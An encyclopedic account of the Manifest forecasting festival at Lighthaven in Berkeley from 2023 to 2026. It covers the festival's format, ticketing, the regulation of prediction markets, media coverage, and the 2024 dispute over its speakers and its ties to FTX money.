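# Manifest, the forecasting festival at Lighthaven in Berkeley, 2023 to 2026

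## What Manifest is and how the weekend is run

Manifest is a yearly weekend festival for people interested in forecasting and prediction markets. It began in September 2023, moved to June the next year, and has always been held at Lighthaven, an event campus in Berkeley, California, that was formerly the Rose Garden Inn. The host is Manifold, a company with a prediction-market website. Manifund, a non-profit grant-maker that grew out of Manifold, co-hosted the 2024 and 2025 editions. Talks also cover economics, AI, genetics, fiction and casino gambling, and the organisers have had trouble saying what the event is. In *Manifesting Manifest*, Rachel Weinberg (2024) quotes her co-organiser Austin Chen's description of it as "halfway between EAG and Vibecamp". EAG is EA Global, the main conference series of the effective altruism movement, and Vibecamp is a camping festival for people who know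 each other from Twitter.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if it rains in Berkeley on Saturday, and trades at 70 cents. A trader who thinks the chance of rain is 80% expects to gain 10 cents on each contract (0.8 × $1 − $0.70) and buys, while one who thinks it is 60% sells. Their orders move the price until the two sides balance, so observers read the price as a probability, here 70%.

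Kalshi and Polymarket run prediction markets with real money. The Roosevelt Institute's *Prediction Markets Across Sports, Media, and Finance* describes how, within a few years, prediction markets went from obscure tools in policy and academic circles to fixtures of American life. By 2026 they were competing with sportsbooks, according to Semafor's *Super Bowl puts prediction markets in the spotlight*. On Manifold, users write their own questions and trade in a play currency called mana. According to Economist Writing Every Day's *Woodstock for Nerds*, play-money markets did surprisingly well against real-money markets in the 2022 US midterm elections, though Manifold co-founder Stephen Grugett conceded at the 2024 festival that one good election could be a coincidence.

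Two communities besides forecasters matter to the festival: rationalists and effective altruists (EAs). Rationalists gather around the web forum LessWrong and share an interest in reasoning well under uncertainty and in the risks from AI. EAs try to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and count AI safety among them. Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit led by Oliver Habryka, runs both LessWrong and Lighthaven, the festival's venue. In *Last chance get tickets to Manifest 2023* (2023) the organisers invited everyone in the forecasting, EA and LessWrong communities. Manifest's 2026 announcement has a longer list that includes AI safety, finance, policy and writing. These lists show whom the organisers wanted to attract, which is weaker evidence of a community's importance to the festival than attendance would be.

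| Edition | Dates | Hosts | Attendance | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 22–24 September | Manifold | about 250 | organisers' rounded count |
| 2024 | 7–9 June | Manifold and Manifund | 500 to 600 | one organiser's estimates |
| 2025 | 6–8 June | Manifold and Manifund | not known | – |
| 2026 | 12–14 June | Manifold | 500 to 650 | target, two months ahead |

The first figure comes from Manifest's website for 2024. Weinberg gives two versions of the second, writing of "five hundred people" about to arrive and later, in the same essay, of a 600-person event. If the organisers came near their target for 2026, the festival doubled in size after its first year and then grew little.

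### A main stage and an open schedule

The organisers book the main-stage talks before the weekend and leave other rooms and time slots free, where anyone with a ticket can schedule a session. These attendee-run sessions make Manifest an unconference, an event whose attendees write the schedule. In 2026, attendees could still add sessions during the festival. Weinberg had such a low opinion of the existing scheduling software that she built an app from scratch for 2024.

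Chen had learned to trust attendees at an earlier conference, Future Forum, where their own sessions turned out to be a strength. He reasons in Manifold's *The recipe for a festival with a median score of 10/10* that people can be more creative than the organiser. But at any given hour of an unconference, the volunteers may have offered nothing worth hearing. When the organisers of Manifest x DC, a one-day offshoot in Washington in November 2025, considered which parts of the festival would work at a different venue, they singled out the programmed main stage as something most unconferences lack. Because a prepared talk is always available, attendees can host narrow or experimental sessions, and anyone who gets bored can go to the main stage.

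The 2024 schedule shows how varied Manifest's sessions are. Eight started at three o'clock on the Saturday. In Rat Park, where the festival also opened and closed, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked what AI's equivalent of March 2020 would look like. Razib Khan's session in Eigen Hall was on the future of biology. Ozzie Gooen explained forecasts written as computer functions in Bayes Ground, and Misha Glouberman taught forecasters how to talk to the unconvinced in Bayes Attic. Robin Hanson, an economist and a pioneer of prediction markets, joined a discussion of futarchy, the idea of using markets to make decisions. A writer helped people who were stuck on their novels, a researcher presented theories of psychological growth, and seven to nine people played Blood on the Clocktower, a game of bluffing and deduction. Half of these sessions concerned forecasting, markets or AI. With 500 to 600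 people on site, the average audience was at most 75, and surely smaller, because many people skip the sessions.

Sessions could also depart from their plans. The economist James Bailey had scheduled an informal nine o'clock chat about academic research on prediction markets, but Hanson walked in, everybody wanted to question him, and he took over the session "in a good way", according to Economist Writing Every Day. Hanson argued that the field's biggest open question is why demand for prediction markets is so low.

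### Nooks, firepits and wrestling

Chen's notes repeat the old observation that the best part of a conference is the corridor, and call Lighthaven "corridor++", programmer's shorthand for an improved corridor. The campus has several houses and halls around a courtyard with a gazebo, and between them are a walled garden, outdoor firepits and many corners that seat a few people. Lightcone's staff work there every day, so they have reason to fix whatever is awkward about the place. Some attendees also sleep there. *Approximate Manifest tickets/travel/accommodation costs*, a Manifold user's collection of practical details, reports on-site beds for about half the attendees, from around $100 a night.

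The Night Market, held on one evening of the weekend, is free and open to everyone. It has run since the first edition. It was on the Saturday in 2024, then moved to the Friday in 2025 and 2026, when the organisers combined it with a career fair where sponsors recruit. Stallholders sell crafts and food, trade skills, tell fortunes, or present posters about their research. At a stall known as the black market, someone once offered the right to choose a baby's middle name.

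The other entertainment is hard to separate from the programme. On the Saturday evening in 2024, Keri Warr described building an internal prediction market at the AI company Anthropic, and on the Sunday afternoon ran two hours of wrestling in Rat Park, open to beginners. A poker tournament named after Polymarket had six qualifying tables and a final. Michael Wheatley told the story of a historical event while the audience bet on how it would end. Late at night people moved to the firepits, once for a talk about deliberately grieving for things one has lost.

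### Ten days at Lighthaven

Since 2024 Manifest has been the last part of a longer season. LessOnline, Lightcone's festival for bloggers, particularly rationalist ones, takes place the weekend before. As at Manifest, anyone with a ticket can add sessions to the schedule. Ben Pace and the Lightcone team suggest formats, such as the memo session, in which a small group reads a short essay on the spot and then questions its author, ideally about a claim that some of them reject. The team expected about 700 people at one recent LessOnline, which would make it at least as large as Manifest.

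Summer Camp fills the weekdays between LessOnline and Manifest. It is loosely organised, and people work side by side during the day and spend the evenings on workshops, karaoke, games and talk by the fire. In 2026 LessOnline ran 5–7 June, Summer Camp 8–11 June and Manifest 12–14 June. Visitors can come to any combination, and buyers of all three tickets saved $200 in 2024 and $350 in 2026. The discount gives forecasters a reason to spend a week among rationalists, and it gives LessWrong bloggers a reason to stay for Manifest. The organisers said in 2024 that they hoped repeated meetings over ten days would start more collaborations than two or three days could.

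### Betting on the festival

Manifold's users write questions about almost anything, including the festival. Before the 2024 edition they traded on how many people would attend. In 2025 the organisers put a market beside each of 16 notable guests on Manifest's website, under the line "They told us they're coming - bet on whether they will!" The page shows 100% for 14 of them, including Nate Silver, the election statistician, and 0% for Michael Lewis, the author of *Moneyball*, and Luana Lopes Lara, a co-founder of Kalshi. Live odds are rarely at 0% or 100% for every guest, so these are almost certainly final results, which would mean 14 guests came and two did not.

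Before the weekend, ticket buyers can use a market of this kind to judge how likely an advertised speaker is to appear. Organisers of any conference are tempted to advertise a famous name on the strength of a friendly email. If Lewis's market had stood at 60% in May, for example, a buyer willing to pay $100 extra to hear him should have valued the prospect at about $60, and someone coming only for him might have waited to buy a ticket.

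The same market rewards whoever knows most. If Lewis had already decided in May to stay at home, he could have bet against his own attendance. With the market at 60%, a contract paying 100 mana if he failed to appear cost 40, so he could have made 60 mana on each of the first few and less on later ones, because his purchases would have raised the price. They would also have pushed the displayed chance of his attendance towards zero, so ticket buyers would have learned of the cancellation before anyone announced it. The traders who had believed the guest list would have lost mana. A guest also has the less wholesome advantage of controlling the outcome, since one who was still undecided could bet against attending and then stay at home.

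Some of the festival's other markets make that second advantage part of the game. In 2024 people bet on which topics a comedian would get a laugh about. When the market closed, anyone present could perform, including people who wanted to joke about a topic they had bet on, but the judges still had to find that the audience had laughed.

Manifold's circle treats insider trading lightly, and the organisers listed it among the pastimes of the first edition. A few months earlier, Manifold's users had argued over a more serious case, a market on the statement about AI extinction risk organised by the Center for AI Safety. One trader, who had signed the statement and heard a rumour that it would come out at two in the morning, stayed up refreshing the page and bet as soon as it appeared. In the discussion of *A Manifold Market "Leaked" the AI Extinction Statement*, one participant leaned towards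 leaving the market up but thought that people should not have traded on what they knew, since some information does harm when it leaks. Leaking a speaker's travel plans would hardly do such harm, and the bets are in mana, though mana may have some value, since Manifold offered festival tickets in its Mana Shop in 2026.

### Who gets in and what it costs

Anyone can buy a ticket to Manifest. EA Global, by contrast, screens its applicants, and it rejected Chen the first time he applied. Weinberg lists inviting everyone as one of Chen's principles, and quotes him supporting the blogger Scott Alexander's call to open up EA Global, on the ground that many great attendees would fail an admissions screen. The crowd at Manifest is still far from random, mainly because the organisers court the people they want. Chen spent about 70% of his preparation time for the first edition writing to such people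 and pleading with them to come. For 2026 the organisers promised "well-curated attendees", which is in slight tension with open ticket sales.

In 2023 students and employees of forecasting organisations attended free. In 2024 the standard ticket cost $399 until mid-May, when the organisers planned to raise it to $499. They planned another increase a week before the festival. Student and supporter prices did not change. The Manifold user's list, which probably dates from 2025, gives prices of $538 for a standard ticket, $350 for students, $100 for volunteers and $3,000 for supporters, and includes no help with travel.

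The logistics lead of Manifest x DC explained the reasoning behind such prices in *Lighthaven-ish ticket strategy*, a November 2025 post based on that year's LessOnline, Manifest and Metagame, a third festival at Lighthaven. The strategy has three parts, which reinforce each other: a large early discount, price rises announced in advance, and generous refunds until shortly before the event. At 2024 prices, if a buyer had paid $399 in April and got a full refund in late May, the organisers could have resold the place for $499. The buyer would also have been more reluctant to cancel, knowing that the price had risen. Organisers benefit most from receiving money early, because they must pay deposits and order food long before the last tickets sell. The post also defends charging friends different prices, on the grounds that money is worth more when it arrives early.

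Buying a ticket early can also make someone more likely to attend. The post's writer was unsure about going to Metagame and asked its organiser whether to buy early, with even odds of wanting a refund, or wait. The organiser advised buying because having the ticket would make attendance more likely, and it did. It is less clear how closely Manifest follows the scheme on refunds. LessOnline gives full refunds until the day it starts, but Pace warns its visitors that Manifest may have "a totally different refund policy".

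## The first edition, September 2023

On 6 May 2023 Austin Chen, one of Manifold's three co-founders, went to a meetup at Lighthaven for readers of Scott Alexander's blog. He thought it would "probably be pretty easy to do a conference here", and asked Habryka whether he could. The festival opened less than twenty weeks after the meetup. In his notes for Manifold, Chen put the venue first among the reasons for the festival's success and wrote that without Lighthaven there would have been no Manifest.

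For most of that period, Chen and Saul Munn planned the event in their spare time. Chen had taken on Munn, then a college freshman, after two video calls, and considers that decision one of his best bets ever. They published *Announcing Manifest 2023 (Sep 22-24 in Berkeley)* on 14 August, less than six weeks before the event. As the event outgrew the original idea, David Chee began helping, though Chen is not sure he ever formally asked him to. Rachel Shu, who knew both prediction markets and the venue, joined as videographer. Brooke Bowman joined as community contact and ended up helping wherever things got busy.

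Chen described the event as "halfway between EAG and Vibecamp". He wanted it to be intellectual but also fun, and above all something he would want to attend himself. Habryka had run the first EA Global (EAG), and Bowman was also the chief executive of Vibecamp.

He spent 70% of his preparation time inviting writers he read obsessively and acquaintances from San Francisco and Berkeley who he thought should meet each other, even if they knew nothing about forecasting. The early guest list in *Forecasting Festival hosted by Manifold* reflects this approach. Of the eleven guests from outside Manifold, three had roles in forecasting or prediction markets: Robin Hanson, Polymarket's chief executive Shayne Coplan, and Josh Rosenberg of the Forecasting Research Institute. One, Robert Miles, worked on AI safety. The rest included a sex researcher, a political streamer and an adviser to the payments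 company Stripe.

Pleading with people to attend did not always work. According to Accrue's *Manifest Conference*, a listing of the organisers' own markets, the AI-safety researcher and LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky came, but Philip Tetlock, author of *Superforecasting*, and Julia Galef, author of *The Scout Mindset*, did not. Chen's reply in Manifold's *In response to a Manifest conference speaker withdrawing* (2023) records that one speaker withdrew because Chen had invited the writer Richard Hanania. The quarrel over such invitations grew much larger the next year.

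### A hotel that AI-safety money had rebuilt

The venue was still changing its name from the Rose Garden Inn to Lighthaven. The festival's website, Manifold's *Manifest* (2023), gave directions to "the Lighthaven campus" but described the Rose Garden Inn as gorgeous in its list of reasons to come. Lightcone had bought the inn for $16.5 million with a loan from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety. In the forum thread *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, Habryka called it "an extremely run-down hotel" and said he deeply hated its mould and water damage. The renovation cost about $6 million more.

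Habryka explains in *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* that the project began when money for AI safety and rationalist community building was much easier to get. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX never paid for Lighthaven directly, but its people urged Lightcone to expand aggressively, and Habryka did not plan for the campus to break even. He designed it for conversations among two to six people. A nook that seats at most eight forces a growing group to split, whereas twenty people can gather around one speaker in a conference hallway. Forecasters held their first festival in a place that donors interested in AI risk had financed and rationalists had designed. This was probably the strongest tie between the communities in 2023.

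Lightcone also gained from the festival. *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings*, which offered the seven-building campus for general hire, quoted a Manifest attendee who compared the place to a house party crossed with Disneyland. Munn added that guests of honour exclaimed over the venue about two thirds of the time when he showed them in. The advertised rate for conferences was roughly $100 to $250 per person per day, or $75,000 to $187,500 for 250 people over three days. That is a large sum for a start-up's side project, though Lightcone gave big discounts to events it thought good for the world.

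### Rival markets and a refusal from Washington

The festival's sponsors were Kalshi, Polymarket, Sovereign and Metaculus, a site that collects forecasts from its users without any trading. Kalshi and Polymarket both offered real-money trading. Kalshi was a designated contract market, an exchange licensed by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of derivatives. Polymarket was its cryptocurrency-based competitor.

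Manifold avoided the licensing problem by using play money. In August, South Korean scientists' claim to have made a room-temperature superconductor, LK-99, set off weeks of argument online. Manifold's users were already betting on whether the result would hold up. Manifold told its investors that the episode had brought 277,000 visitors in 30 days, and that because it used play money it had not had to wait for regulatory approval, adding "(ahem, Kalshi)". By September, Kalshi was the festival's co-sponsor.

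In June, Kalshi had submitted contracts on which party would control each chamber of Congress. The CFTC (2023) prohibited them on 22 September, the day the festival opened, on the grounds that they involved gaming and activity unlawful under state law, and were contrary to the public interest.

The fullest account of what people at the festival thought of this is Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 10/30/23* (2023), by Scott Alexander. Pratik Chougule, who led a lobbying group called the Coalition for Political Forecasting, told his audience that the official grounds mattered less than a fear among CFTC staff that they would have to determine election results. If Biden beat Trump in 2024 and Trump alleged fraud, courts, Congress and election officials would normally deal with the allegation. But if people held contracts on the result, election fraud would also be a kind of financial fraud,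 and the CFTC would have to deal with it.

The chairman's explanation partly supports Chougule's account. Rostin Behnam (2023), in *Statement of Chairman Rostin Behnam Regarding CFTC Order*, argued that approval would make the CFTC an "election cop". But he also defended the gaming and state-law grounds at length, so Chougule may have played them down too much.

Alexander thought the fear was a stretch. An exchange could ask whether a named source will certify Biden as the winner, and traders would already have factored the chance of fraud into the price. That wording settles who gets paid, but it does less to address Behnam's other worry, false reporting and manipulation during the campaign. However precisely the exchange had defined victory, someone could buy a contract at 50 cents, circulate a fake poll, and sell at 55. A regulator responsible for honest trading would then have to investigate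 polling, and Behnam said he did not want the agency involved in polling or political fundraising.

Chougule did not expect the government to relax soon. He thought there had been a chance late in the Trump administration, but that the disputes over the 2020 election and then the collapse of FTX had ended it. He did think a busy CFTC would probably leave small projects alone. His pessimism about the regulator was reasonable, but Kalshi sued and in October 2024, about thirteen months after the festival, won the right to run an election market weeks before the presidential vote. According to Vanity Fair, it took in more than $100 million in wagers.

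### Coal mines and newsrooms

Legal permission alone would not create demand for forecasts. In 2023, Hanson compared prediction markets to steam engines, which the ancient Greeks had but which did not catch on until the Industrial Revolution. To prosper, a seller had to do more than advertise engines to the general public. Someone had to find a job for which the crude engines of the day were worth their cost, learn that trade thoroughly, and build a version its customers could use easily. The first such job was pumping water out of coal mines. Hanson returned to the problem of weak demand at the 2024 festival.

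Hanson was less sure what the first practical use of prediction markets would be, but he proposed hiring. At the start of a hiring round, managers would bet on which candidates would earn good evaluations or promotions after a set period. Even a company with a working market would have to decide who should trade, how to train them and what counts as success. Hanson expected the seller to improve its answers with each customer until it had a product that firms could buy ready-made.

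Under the proposal, if a firm hired one of five finalists, only that person's market could pay out on job performance, and the firm would have to cancel the other four. It would learn nothing about whether the traders were right about the rejected candidates, and it would wait about a year for its one result. The market would also have to improve on the interviews, tests and references that firms already use. Hiring could still work as a first niche, but a firm would need to fill many similar posts before it could tell whether its traders were any good.

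Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* met others at the festival who wanted to go further. They thought a company should open a market on every new employee's performance, find out over time who predicted best, and put those people in charge of recruitment. Roose described the idea in a podcast episode excerpted in *Prediction markets covered in the NYT podcast Hard Fork*, and his co-host Casey Newton said it sounded "so unbelievably stressful".

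Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, described the same lack of demand in journalism. Many reporters have never heard of prediction markets. Those who have expect their editors to cut anything unfamiliar, which is reasonable, because explaining a market halfway through an article about something else distracts the reader. Newspapers also like to quote people with respectable affiliations. Matthews had wanted to cite a member of Samotsvety, a leading group of forecasters, but expected an editor to ask why anyone should trust people with a strange Russian name. An editor would not raise that objection to the same forecast from a fellow of the Forecasting Research Institute.

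Alexander, who shared the stage with Matthews, thought the solution was for more people to know about prediction markets. Manifold posted a recording of the session, *"Prediction Markets in Journalism" with Dylan Matthews and Scott Alexander*, and offered mana for the best comments. One commenter described a problem that neither familiarity nor a better affiliation would solve. The commenter had opened a market on how a government shutdown would affect the stock market. Hardly anyone traded, and the price was still 46% after the answer was public, so a newspaper that quoted it would have misinformed its readers.

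Thin trading also weakens Alexander's suggestion to Roose that the *Times* could print market odds beneath its articles. Newton feared that partisans would rig the odds as they used to rig Twitter polls. This is expensive in a busy market. If partisans push a candidate from 50% to 80%, everyone else can buy the opposite contract for 20 cents, which should bring the price back down. But if nobody is watching the market, the false odds may remain.

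### AI, embryos and a failed debate

Alexander's highlights included talks on forecasting AI by Isabel Juniewicz and Matthew Barnett. Most of his other highlights had little to do with AI. Stephen Grugett explained how to write trading bots and how automated market makers work, which are programs that trade with users when no one else will. Two people from Insight Prediction, another prediction market, discussed predicting war. Jonathan Anomaly spoke about choosing embryos by their genes, and a group of local parents talked about having more children. Alexander enjoyed both sessions, though he admitted that the embryo talk had only a strained connection to prediction markets and that he noticed none in the parents' session.

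Yudkowsky, the best-known AI-safety figure at the festival, debated Steven Bonnell, the political streamer known as Destiny. Alexander called the debate "awful". The debaters could not find anything to disagree about and turned to the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of medicines, but neither really knew what it did.

Destiny and Yudkowsky did have something to disagree about. Liron Shapira's *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End*, an interview from 2026, includes a 2017 clip in which Destiny says that by the time people can build self-improving AI, they will have worked so hard on it that they will know what they are creating. Yudkowsky has spent much of his career arguing against that sort of reassurance. At the start of the interview, Destiny still put the chance of human extinction within a hundred years, from any cause, below 1%. He also said he had not read much of Yudkowsky's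 work. So the debate seems to have failed for lack of preparation, and it is poor evidence that forecasters and AI-safety people had nothing to argue about.

### The *New York Times* at the festival

Roose attended because one of Manifold's founders invited him after he and Newton mentioned the company's market on the supposed superconductor LK-99 on their podcast, with some snide remarks about gamblers. His article, which the organisers excerpted in *NYT on the Manifest forecasting conference*, called the event "equal parts Math Olympiad and Burning Man". He had expected a statistics conference full of men in dress shirts comparing models, but he described a crowd of tech workers, bloggers, economists, students and "assorted wonks".

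Roose's article opens with a prediction market on whether there would be an orgy at the festival. The odds were 28% when he arrived, 47% on the second day and 100% on the third. He reports that an orgy took place and that he was not invited. Chen's list of the weekend's entertainments includes it with question marks. Readers on LessWrong disputed the article's opening line, in which Roose wrote that he had never attended a business conference with such a chance of an orgy. One argued from the intermediate value theorem that if he had ever been at an event where the chance started below 28% and an orgy followed, the chance must have passed through 28%. Another replied that probabilities can jump, so the chance could have skipped that value.

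The organisers had braced for mockery and judged the piece "very fair, perhaps even positive". Roose took the ideas seriously. On the podcast he described a real movement and credited the rationalists with its recent revival. He had first seen people betting on the future among AI researchers, who wagered on the year artificial general intelligence would arrive. So an outside reporter had noticed, at least in the Bay Area, the same overlap that the organisers assumed when they sent the festival's invitations.

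Roose and Newton were more doubtful about betting with real money. One of Roose's interviewees had taken out his phone mid-conversation and bet heavily that the *Times* would cover Manifold that year. People at the festival defended such trades, arguing that insiders bring the best information to a market. Newton saw this as a reason to "keep them away from the real economy". He recalled cryptocurrency promoters making the same case for giving everyone a financial stake, and thought the stakes had mostly made people behave worse. Roose worried about a society that gambles on everything all the time.

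The publicity still seems to have helped Manifold. Its user numbers jumped in October, which Astral Codex Ten attributed mainly to the article and partly to people betting on the war in Gaza.

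## The 2024 edition and the dispute over its speakers

Rachel Weinberg, Austin Chen and Saul Munn organised the second edition, which ran from 7 to 9 June 2024. Weinberg and Chen, who are married, both worked at Manifund, and Munn had co-founded OPTIC, which runs forecasting competitions for students. Weinberg, who was 21 and in the last month of pregnancy, had been ready for a weekend of emergencies, but the organisers kept checking with each other for problems and finding none. Attendees who filled in the feedback form gave an average of 9.0 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend the festival to a friend. Chen, posting as Austin (2024), reported the score nine days after the festival ended in *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?*, where he also defended his guest list.

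The organisers had billed the first festival as a forecasting event, but it included talks on many other subjects. For 2024 they chose the theme "predictions, markets, and mechanisms", which Weinberg thought more honest. The theme covered Byrne Hobart's session on discount rates, which people use to compare money now with money later, and Jay Baxter's on Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) that favours corrections accepted by people who usually disagree. Weinberg admitted that the theme did not obviously fit Robin Hanson and the philosopher Agnes Callard's debate about humanist and scientific culture.

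The festival's website featured 57 people. By a rough grouping, twelve worked on forecasting or market design, eight on AI safety, seven on biology or birth rates, and seven in technology and finance. Ten were mainly writers or podcasters, and the other thirteen included Callard and a game designer.

The AI-safety guests were Eliezer Yudkowsky; Nate Soares, who runs the research institute that Yudkowsky founded; Katja Grace, who surveys researchers about the future of AI; Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, then the largest EA funder; Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI risk; Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. Only Cotra, Mann and Elmore gave sessions, whereas all seven guests in the biology and birth-rate group had a slot. Yudkowsky appeared on the schedule only for an auction of his hat and tie. The AI-safety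 guests did want to be there. Yudkowsky and Grace had bought tickets before the organisers contacted them, and the festival's website, Manifest (2024), lists Soares among its supporters.

### AI on the schedule

Several sessions needed both forecasters and AI-safety people, so they are better evidence of a link between the two groups than the guest list is. In his talk, Joshua Clymer asked forecasters to help estimate how much harm an AI model would do. AI companies test whether their models are dangerous, but a test score does not measure that harm. If a model solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises, for example, someone still has to estimate the chance that it will contribute to a serious break-in within a year.

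Josh Rosenberg of the Forecasting Research Institute, Scott Alexander and Misha Glouberman discussed why people disagree so much about AI risk. Rosenberg's institute had run a tournament and a joint project in which people with very different estimates tried to persuade each other, and hardly anyone's opinion changed. Another session produced questions that people could bet on from the claims in *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's new essay predicting superintelligence and nationalised AI laboratories within a few years.

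Other speakers discussed policy. Mann explained how Anthropic ties its safety measures to what its models can do. Daniel Filan proposed punitive damages for AI accidents that come close to catastrophe. Because no one could sue after human extinction, courts would charge companies for that risk when a smaller accident exposed it.

At noon on the Saturday, Elmore debated Brian Chau on whether to pause AI or accelerate it. Elmore runs PauseAI US. Chau ran Alliance for the Future, a group that supports effective accelerationism, the view that people should develop technology as fast as they can. Chen was unsure which side was right, so he had invited Chau for this debate, even though his own organisation, Manifund, supported PauseAI US as its fiscal sponsor and handled its money. The debate was scheduled for the attic, at the same hour as an interview with Cotra and a talk called "How to make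 superbabies".

### Hanania's first invitation

The dispute over guests began in 2023 with Richard Hanania, a right-leaning political writer. That August, HuffPost reported that he had written white-nationalist commentary under a pseudonym in the early 2010s. Hanania denounced those views, and Chen kept him on the guest list for the first festival.

Manifold published Chen's reply to the speaker who withdrew over Hanania's invitation. Chen gave three reasons for inviting Hanania. Hanania had promoted prediction markets and had run a forecasting tournament with Manifold. He had also admitted he was wrong, and Chen believed in second chances. Prediction markets exist so that people can disagree productively, and Chen thought a Manifold conference should work the same way. He urged the speaker to come and argue, and asked what the festival would be like if only people who agreed with Hanania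 spoke. But that concern is also a reason not to have invited Hanania, since this speaker would otherwise have stayed.

Hanania returned in 2024 as a featured guest, although he gave no talk.

### The Guardian's allegations

On 16 June 2024 the Guardian published an article by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston headlined *Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties*. Bankman-Fried had founded FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. Wilson and Winston alleged that Manifest had hosted people linked to scientific racism, meaning claims of racial inferiority presented as science. They named Hanania and four others. Jonathan Anomaly had written a paper called "Defending Eugenics". Razib Khan had lost a contract to write opinion pieces for the *New York Times* after Gawker reported on his contributions to outlets including VDare, which Wilson and Winston called an anti-immigrant website. Stephen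 Hsu had resigned as a vice-president of Michigan State University after protesters accused him of promoting scientific racism. Chau had made online comments that Wilson and Winston called racist and sexist.

An attendee replied in Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024) that Anomaly uses "eugenics" for voluntary choices, such as screening embryos, while many readers would think of forced sterilisation. The writer also objected that the Guardian had attacked Khan for where he published, not for anything he wrote, and said that Hanania had apologised and now spends much of his time mocking the populist right.

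The article's claims about money came from a lawsuit in which FTX's bankruptcy estate sought to recover about $5 million for creditors from Lightcone and its parent charity, the Center for Applied Rationality. The estate alleged that some of this money had helped buy Lighthaven. Oliver Habryka denied that any FTX money had gone into the purchase. He also said he never received the request for comment that the Guardian said he had not answered. The article had also wrongly described Manifund, which makes grants, as a prediction market. According to Quillette, the Guardian took nearly two days to make corrections. The corrected article included Habryka's denial, but not until the tenth paragraph.

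Habryka gave a fuller account in the comments on *Against the Guardian's hit piece on Manifest*, a defence of the festival by Bentham's Bulldog (2024). Lightcone had received about $4 million in grants from FTX in 2022 and had spent most of it on offices, LessWrong and a forum for AI-safety research. FTX had paid the other $1 million as a deposit on the hotel to the title company, the firm that handled the sale. The title company should have returned the deposit once the purchase closed on 4 November 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy a week later, and by Habryka's account the title company could then find nobody to take the money back.

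So FTX helped Lightcone secure the hotel, but if Habryka is right, none of FTX's money reached the seller. The estate's own complaint partly supports him, because it describes a $20 million loan from a company owned by Jaan Tallinn that covered the whole price and $3.5 million of repairs.

A commenter asked why Lightcone had not given the grants back. Habryka answered that Lightcone had already spent or committed the money by the time the fraud came to light, and that the estate had rejected a settlement offer without a counter-offer. He had left some of the estate's letters unanswered in 2023 on the advice of several lawyers, and now thought that was a mistake.

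The two sides later settled, so no court decided whether the estate's allegations were true. In *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka reports that Lightcone had received $4 million from FTX, returned about half of it (roughly $2 million), and spent another 15% (roughly $600,000) on legal fees. Tallinn, the AI-safety donor who had already financed the venue, and an associated funder provided $1.7 million towards the settlement, mostly as an advance on later gifts. Tallinn expected to halve his future donations to Lightcone until he had held back $1.29 million.

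### A friendly witness for the prosecution

The most useful support for the Guardian's account of the guests came from a pseudonymous attendee who had enjoyed the festival, had also attended LessOnline and Summer Camp, and had found people extremely friendly. In *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets* (2024), the attendee called the article flawed, and unfair to Hanson, but agreed that the festival had given a platform to "a lot of problematic people".

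The post counts eight special guests at LessOnline and Manifest whom the writer would associate with eugenics or "human biodiversity", a term that people who believe in innate racial differences often prefer. They made up at most 14% of Manifest's featured guests. The crowd these guests attracted bothered the writer more. Some attendees would tell a stranger that they were interested in "demographics", or use a slur, and watch the reaction. Some of them went on to a party at the home of Curtis Yarvin, a blogger whom the writer describes as anti-democratic. Yarvin organised the party himself and did not attend Manifest.

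Nobody surveyed the attendees about race, so it is hard to know how common such views were. Bentham's Bulldog, who also went to Yarvin's party, wrote that people at Manifest "weren't even disproportionately right-wing". A commenter who had heard a lot of bigotry at the party suggested that guests had avoided the subject around a well-known blogger who was not on the right. If so, prominent attendees would have had trouble judging how common the views were, and the organisers may have too.

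### Chen's defence

Chen said he had chosen about 40 of the 60 or so special guests, and asked critics to be angry with him rather than with Weinberg, Munn or the venue. He looked for people who were notable, had something interesting to share, would enjoy the festival, and would interest the other attendees. Hanania had written to the CFTC in support of Kalshi. Chen had heard Anomaly speak about embryo screening and was impressed that it was nearly practical. He admired the books of Simone and Malcolm Collins, who encourage people to have more children. Stephen Grugett had invited Hsu and Khan. Chen found some of Hanania's tweets distasteful and would not have invited him based on those alone, but he stood by every invitation.

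He also argued that a prediction market needs people who disagree enough to bet against each other, so a festival about markets will attract disagreeable people. He wrote that PredictIt and Polymarket had more right-wing than left-wing users, and that he preferred this to an echo chamber. He hoped that meeting in person would remind opponents that they were all human. The organisers still hired security guards, appointed two people to handle complaints, and kept a short list of people they would not admit because of past misconduct.

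A couple of months before the festival, the three organisers discussed whether they had invited too many controversial people. Chen feared what he called evaporative cooling, in which provocative guests drive reasonable ones away and the remaining crowd becomes more extreme. If 10 people in a group of 100 are provocative and 20 of the others leave because of them, the provocative share rises from 10% to 12.5%, which may drive a few more people away. Chen tried to counter this by inviting guests who were "warm, kind and gracious", among them Grace, Carlsmith and Glouberman, and he thought afterwards that he could have done more of this.

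### The people who stayed away

Peter Wildeford, a professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank, was the sort of person the festival was for. In the comments on Austin Chen's post, he said that he stayed away because of guests with "edgy" opinions, and that he did not want to come and balance them out. He wanted to talk about forecasting. (He did speak at the festival's Washington offshoot the next year.)

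Wildeford first supported his case with an essay by Hanania about pronouns and genocide, then withdrew the example when others pointed out that he had misread it. He also cited a tweet in which Hanania called some people "animals", which Wildeford took to mean black people. When another commenter asked about it, Hanania said he had meant criminals and their apologists, and called the tweet unthinking. Jeff Kaufman suspected that such ambiguity was deliberate, because it lets a writer say something unacceptable and then claim to have meant something milder. Wildeford later apologised to the organisers for his tone but did not change his mind about Hanania.

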